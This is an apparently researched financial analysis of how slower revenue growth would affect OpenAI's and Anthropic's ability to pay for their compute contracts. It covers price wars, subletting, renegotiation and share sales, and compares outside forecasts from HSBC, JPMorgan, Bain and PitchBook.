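Slower revenue growth would make OpenAI run out of cash only a few months sooner, but it would have a much larger effect on how much the company must raise by 2030. Suppose OpenAI starts 2027 with about $100 billion and increases compute spending by 64% a year from $50 billion in 2026, which adds up to the planned total. Its cash would last until about the end of 2028 if revenue grew 77% a year, and until the summer of 2028 if growth halved or stopped.

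The model's main weakness is that much of the $856 billion is planned spending that OpenAI can still change, and no outsider knows how much is firm. If growth halved and investors put in nothing more, OpenAI would have to cut its compute to about 45% of the plan. Its published contracts total about $720 billion. Some of that falls after 2030 or isn't binding, but OpenAI would probably still have to ask suppliers to release it from some contracts to make a cut that deep. The model may also make OpenAI's finances look better than they are, because the company's costs other than compute probably take more than 31% of revenue today.

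### What could slow revenue down

A price war is the most direct threat. If a lab cuts its price by a fraction *d* and had a gross margin of *m*, it needs *m* ÷ (*m* − *d*) times as much usage to make the same gross profit. At Anthropic's 85% margin in the first half of 2026, a 20% price cut pays for itself if customers use 31% more. At OpenAI's reported 33% margin for 2025, they would have to use about 150% more. A 50% cut would require Anthropic's customers to use almost two and a half times as much, and OpenAI would lose money on every sale. (The two companies don't count costs in quite the same way, and serving costs keep falling, so OpenAI has more room than this suggests.)

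Customers respond to lower prices. BestHub's *How AI Companies Spending Billions* summarises an interview in which Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, argued that cheaper compute can raise revenue because people find more uses for it. OpenAI's third-quarter results fit his argument, with revenue rising by almost half while the company was making what The Straits Times called "aggressive price cuts". But OpenAI also had better models that quarter, and some of its gain may have come from Anthropic, which would not raise the labs' combined income.

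Long contracts could make a price war worse. A lab that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of serving the customer, even at a price far below the full cost of the compute. Labs have no reason to sell at such prices while all their chips are in use. But if several labs had spare capacity at once, each would have a reason to undercut the others, as airlines do when they have empty seats, and prices could fall until none of them could pay for their contracts.

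Cheap open-weight models limit what the labs can charge for easier work, and as those models improve, the limit extends to harder work. A lab can still charge a high price for tasks that only its best model does well, which is one reason it can't stop retraining. A lead can shrink quickly, as it did in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks a few unpopular Claude models and one good competitor were enough to slow Anthropic's growth, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

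Anthropic could also lose revenue from customers who break its usage policy. The company estimates that these customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, most of which Anthropic would presumably lose if it fully enforced the policy.

However, demand has exceeded supply for most of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A lab with customers waiting can replace some of those it loses. The evidence of unmet demand was weaker by the third quarter, when Anthropic spent 77% more on compute than in the second but sold only 47% more. Some of the extra compute was overpriced and some went to research, so this doesn't prove that demand no longer exceeded supply. But if chips had still been severely short,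 more of the new capacity should have led to sales.

Anthropic's run rate grew by about 14% in October, so a long period of flat revenue looks unlikely. A few years of much slower growth is plausible, though, and Kahn quotes the company's warning that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time". Slow growth is a more immediate concern for OpenAI, whose revenue was flat in October and November.

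### What a lab could do about it

Suppose Anthropic's revenue went flat and it had to find $68 billion a year from October 2027.

**Cutting R&D** would save little. Most R&D spending is on compute, and under take-or-pay contracts an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one. Anthropic's R&D spending other than compute was about $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, so closing the whole research department would save about $6 billion a year, some of which is paid in shares rather than cash. Moving chips from research to serving would bring in money only if the lab had more customer demand than it could already serve.

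Cutting research would also put revenue at risk. According to BestHub's summary, Rao says Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development even when this makes service worse for customers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do most of the work of improving AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this would cut almost everything else before research.

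Anthropic could **sublet capacity** if its suppliers allowed it. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is used outside the frontier labs, so there are other potential tenants. If Anthropic sublet 30% of its contracted capacity and recovered 60% of what it paid, it would get back about $21 billion a year, less than a third of the gap. It might recover much more if it alone were in trouble, because its rivals would want the chips. If demand had weakened everywhere, other labs would be subletting too, and the rent could fall far below 60% of what Anthropic paid.

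Anthropic can also **delay equipping its sites**. At 22V Research's rates, it would save about $14 billion a year for each gigawatt of leased building it left without chips. But the $900.9 billion probably doesn't include chips Anthropic hasn't ordered, so delaying those orders would avoid new costs without reducing that total.

Some contracts might lapse without Anthropic doing anything. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that suppliers may fail to deliver if they can't borrow. Lenders would be less willing to fund them if AI revenue had stopped growing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without large revenues outside AI data centres. Musk's company competes with those borrowers for tenants, so his account isn't neutral. If he is right, a slowdown would reduce what Anthropic owes but leave it short of compute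 if demand recovered.

Renegotiating is more promising. If suppliers let Anthropic postpone a quarter of the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, it would keep $95 billion for longer, enough for a company with falling revenue to last into 2031. At the 9% interest rate on Broadcom's notes, a three-year delay would add about 30% to the postponed amount.

The suppliers would have good reasons to agree. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), if Anthropic stops paying for the Google chips that an Apollo-led group financed, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Broadcom then has to cover what the main lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion. At the data centres that Fluidstack rents for Anthropic, Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom and Google would usually lose less by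 accepting late payment. Amazon and Microsoft also own Anthropic shares that a default would damage. But a small supplier that needs Anthropic's rent to repay its own loans might be unable to wait.

**Selling shares** would raise the most money. The day before it priced its shares, Anthropic was offering investors 825 million of them at $70 to $78. It sold 980 million at $83, not counting the extra shares its banks could take. Revenue was growing by 14% a month at the time. But even if the company's value fell by 80% from its opening level of about $2 trillion, it could raise the $64 billion needed in the falling-revenue case by selling new investors a stake of about 14%.

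In a panic, there might be no buyers at any reasonable price. On 8 October, when the press corrected its figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell 8%, Oracle's 6% and Broadcom's 5%, according to Cape Fear Advisors, although OpenAI had not lost any sales. A real fall in a lab's revenue would probably make its suppliers' shares fall further, while the lab was asking those suppliers for money.

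Anthropic also has $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, which would cover the gap for less than three months. Raising prices would be the hardest option, because with sales otherwise flat, Anthropic would have to at least double its prices and keep every customer to bring in another $68 billion a year.

Anthropic could probably get through several years without revenue growth by postponing payments, subletting chips and selling shares. These measures work best if the company acts while it still has plenty of cash, because suppliers and investors will offer worse terms once they can see it needs the money. OpenAI has the same options but less time. It would have to do much of this by 2028, and investors already pay for more than half of its costs.

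### Buying too early and buying too late

A lab has to order compute a year or more before it knows its revenue, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that if a lab bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Being wrong about the growth rate by a single year would be enough to bankrupt it.

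Fast growth makes this worse. For example, a lab with $20 billion of revenue that expects to triple it next year might order compute worth 55% of the expected $60 billion, or $33 billion. If the growth arrives a year late, the lab collects $20 billion, spends $5.4 billion (27% of revenue) on other costs, and loses $18.4 billion after paying for the compute. A lab of the same size that expected to grow by 50% would have ordered $16.5 billion of compute, and the same delay would cost it $1.9 billion, about a tenth as much.

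Amodei told Fortune in late 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre (Fortune, 2026). He said at the time that he planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what seemed possible. Rao's advice sounds like the opposite. He recommends planning compute for the top of the range of forecasts and moving chips around when growth is lower, according to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of another interview. He agrees with Amodei about the stakes, and says a lab that buys too much compute goes out of business.

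A standard formula for ordering stock before demand is known helps to explain the difference. If each dollar of missing capacity loses *u* of profit and each dollar of unused capacity loses *v*, the most profitable order is large enough to meet demand with probability

> *u* ÷ (*u* + *v*)

In the first half of 2026, each dollar of cost of revenue brought in about $6.80 of sales. Turning customers away therefore lost up to $5.80 for each dollar of compute a lab was short, while each idle dollar of compute lost $1. With these figures, the formula gives 85%, close to the top of the range, as Rao suggests. But if a lab can rent extra capacity at short notice for 50% more, it doesn't have to turn anyone away. Each dollar of shortage then loses only 50 cents, and the formula gives 33%.

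The formula also treats a loss as just a smaller profit, even though a bankrupt lab can't try again. That is a reason to set a more cautious limit, like Amodei's, on payments the company can't escape. So Rao and Amodei may both be right, if Rao means all the capacity Anthropic might use and Amodei means only the capacity it must pay for. It's unclear from the summaries whether they do.

Anthropic has so far ordered too little compute, which is less expensive than ordering too much. At a 50% premium, short-term compute cost it about $1.7 billion extra in the third quarter, or 10% of revenue. It also lost some sales and goodwill when customers hit their usage limits. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its excess compute from late 2027 would cost about 100% of revenue every year. But ordering cautiously only works if short-term capacity is available, and OpenAI, Google and others may want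 the same chips.

On this reasoning, Anthropic's contracts look less reckless than they do from their total alone. For payments of $117 billion a year to be 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $213 billion, or 2.6 times October's pace. Its revenue pace grew by a larger multiple in the first half of 2026.

### Outside forecasts, from 2025 to now

The best-known warnings about AI spending date from late 2025, and both spending and revenue have since risen faster than most people expected.

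HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030. The bank assumed about $792 billion of data-centre rent and a little over $213 billion of revenue in 2030, based on roughly three billion users and a doubling of the share who pay, to 10%. OpenAI now forecasts $350 billion of revenue for that year, but also plans to spend more. If revenue grew steadily from $36 billion in 2026 to HSBC's $213 billion, and OpenAI kept to its July compute plan, it would need about $370 billion on top of the money it raised in March. The shortfall is therefore larger than HSBC estimated, unless OpenAI sells much more than the bank expected.

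JPMorgan calculated, also in November 2025, that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on its AI investment through 2030, equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined run-rate revenue of about $29 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of October 2026 it was about $131 billion, a fifth of JPMorgan's figure, excluding Google, Microsoft and other companies that sell AI. The combined figure is rough because the two labs count partner sales differently. The comparison with iPhone users is less apt now because businesses pay for most of the growth.

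The consultancy Bain gave the highest figure for the revenue needed. In September 2025 it estimated that meeting demand for AI compute in 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital expenditure a year. Bain reckoned that cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue, so it put the revenue required at $2 trillion, and expected actual revenue to fall $800 billion short. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 alone, some of it unrelated to AI. At Bain's ratio, that total would require almost $3 trillion of revenue. The four companies had combined revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2025, most of it from older businesses, and have been covering the difference with profits, borrowing and share sales.

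JPMorgan and Bain asked whether the whole industry's investment will pay off. But a lab can meet its payments for years while its suppliers earn a poor return, or go bankrupt while the industry does well.

PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's margin is now much higher, which lowers the revenue it needs, but its shares opened at about twice that valuation, which raises it. In Cape Fear Advisors' earlier analysis, if next year's revenue were about $82 billion, a buyer at $2 trillion would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years, less than US government bonds would pay. If revenue were $193 billion, the return would be 11.4% to 13.9%. Anthropic could pay its suppliers from income with revenue of about $160 billion a year, so slower growth could badly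 disappoint shareholders long before it put the payments at risk.
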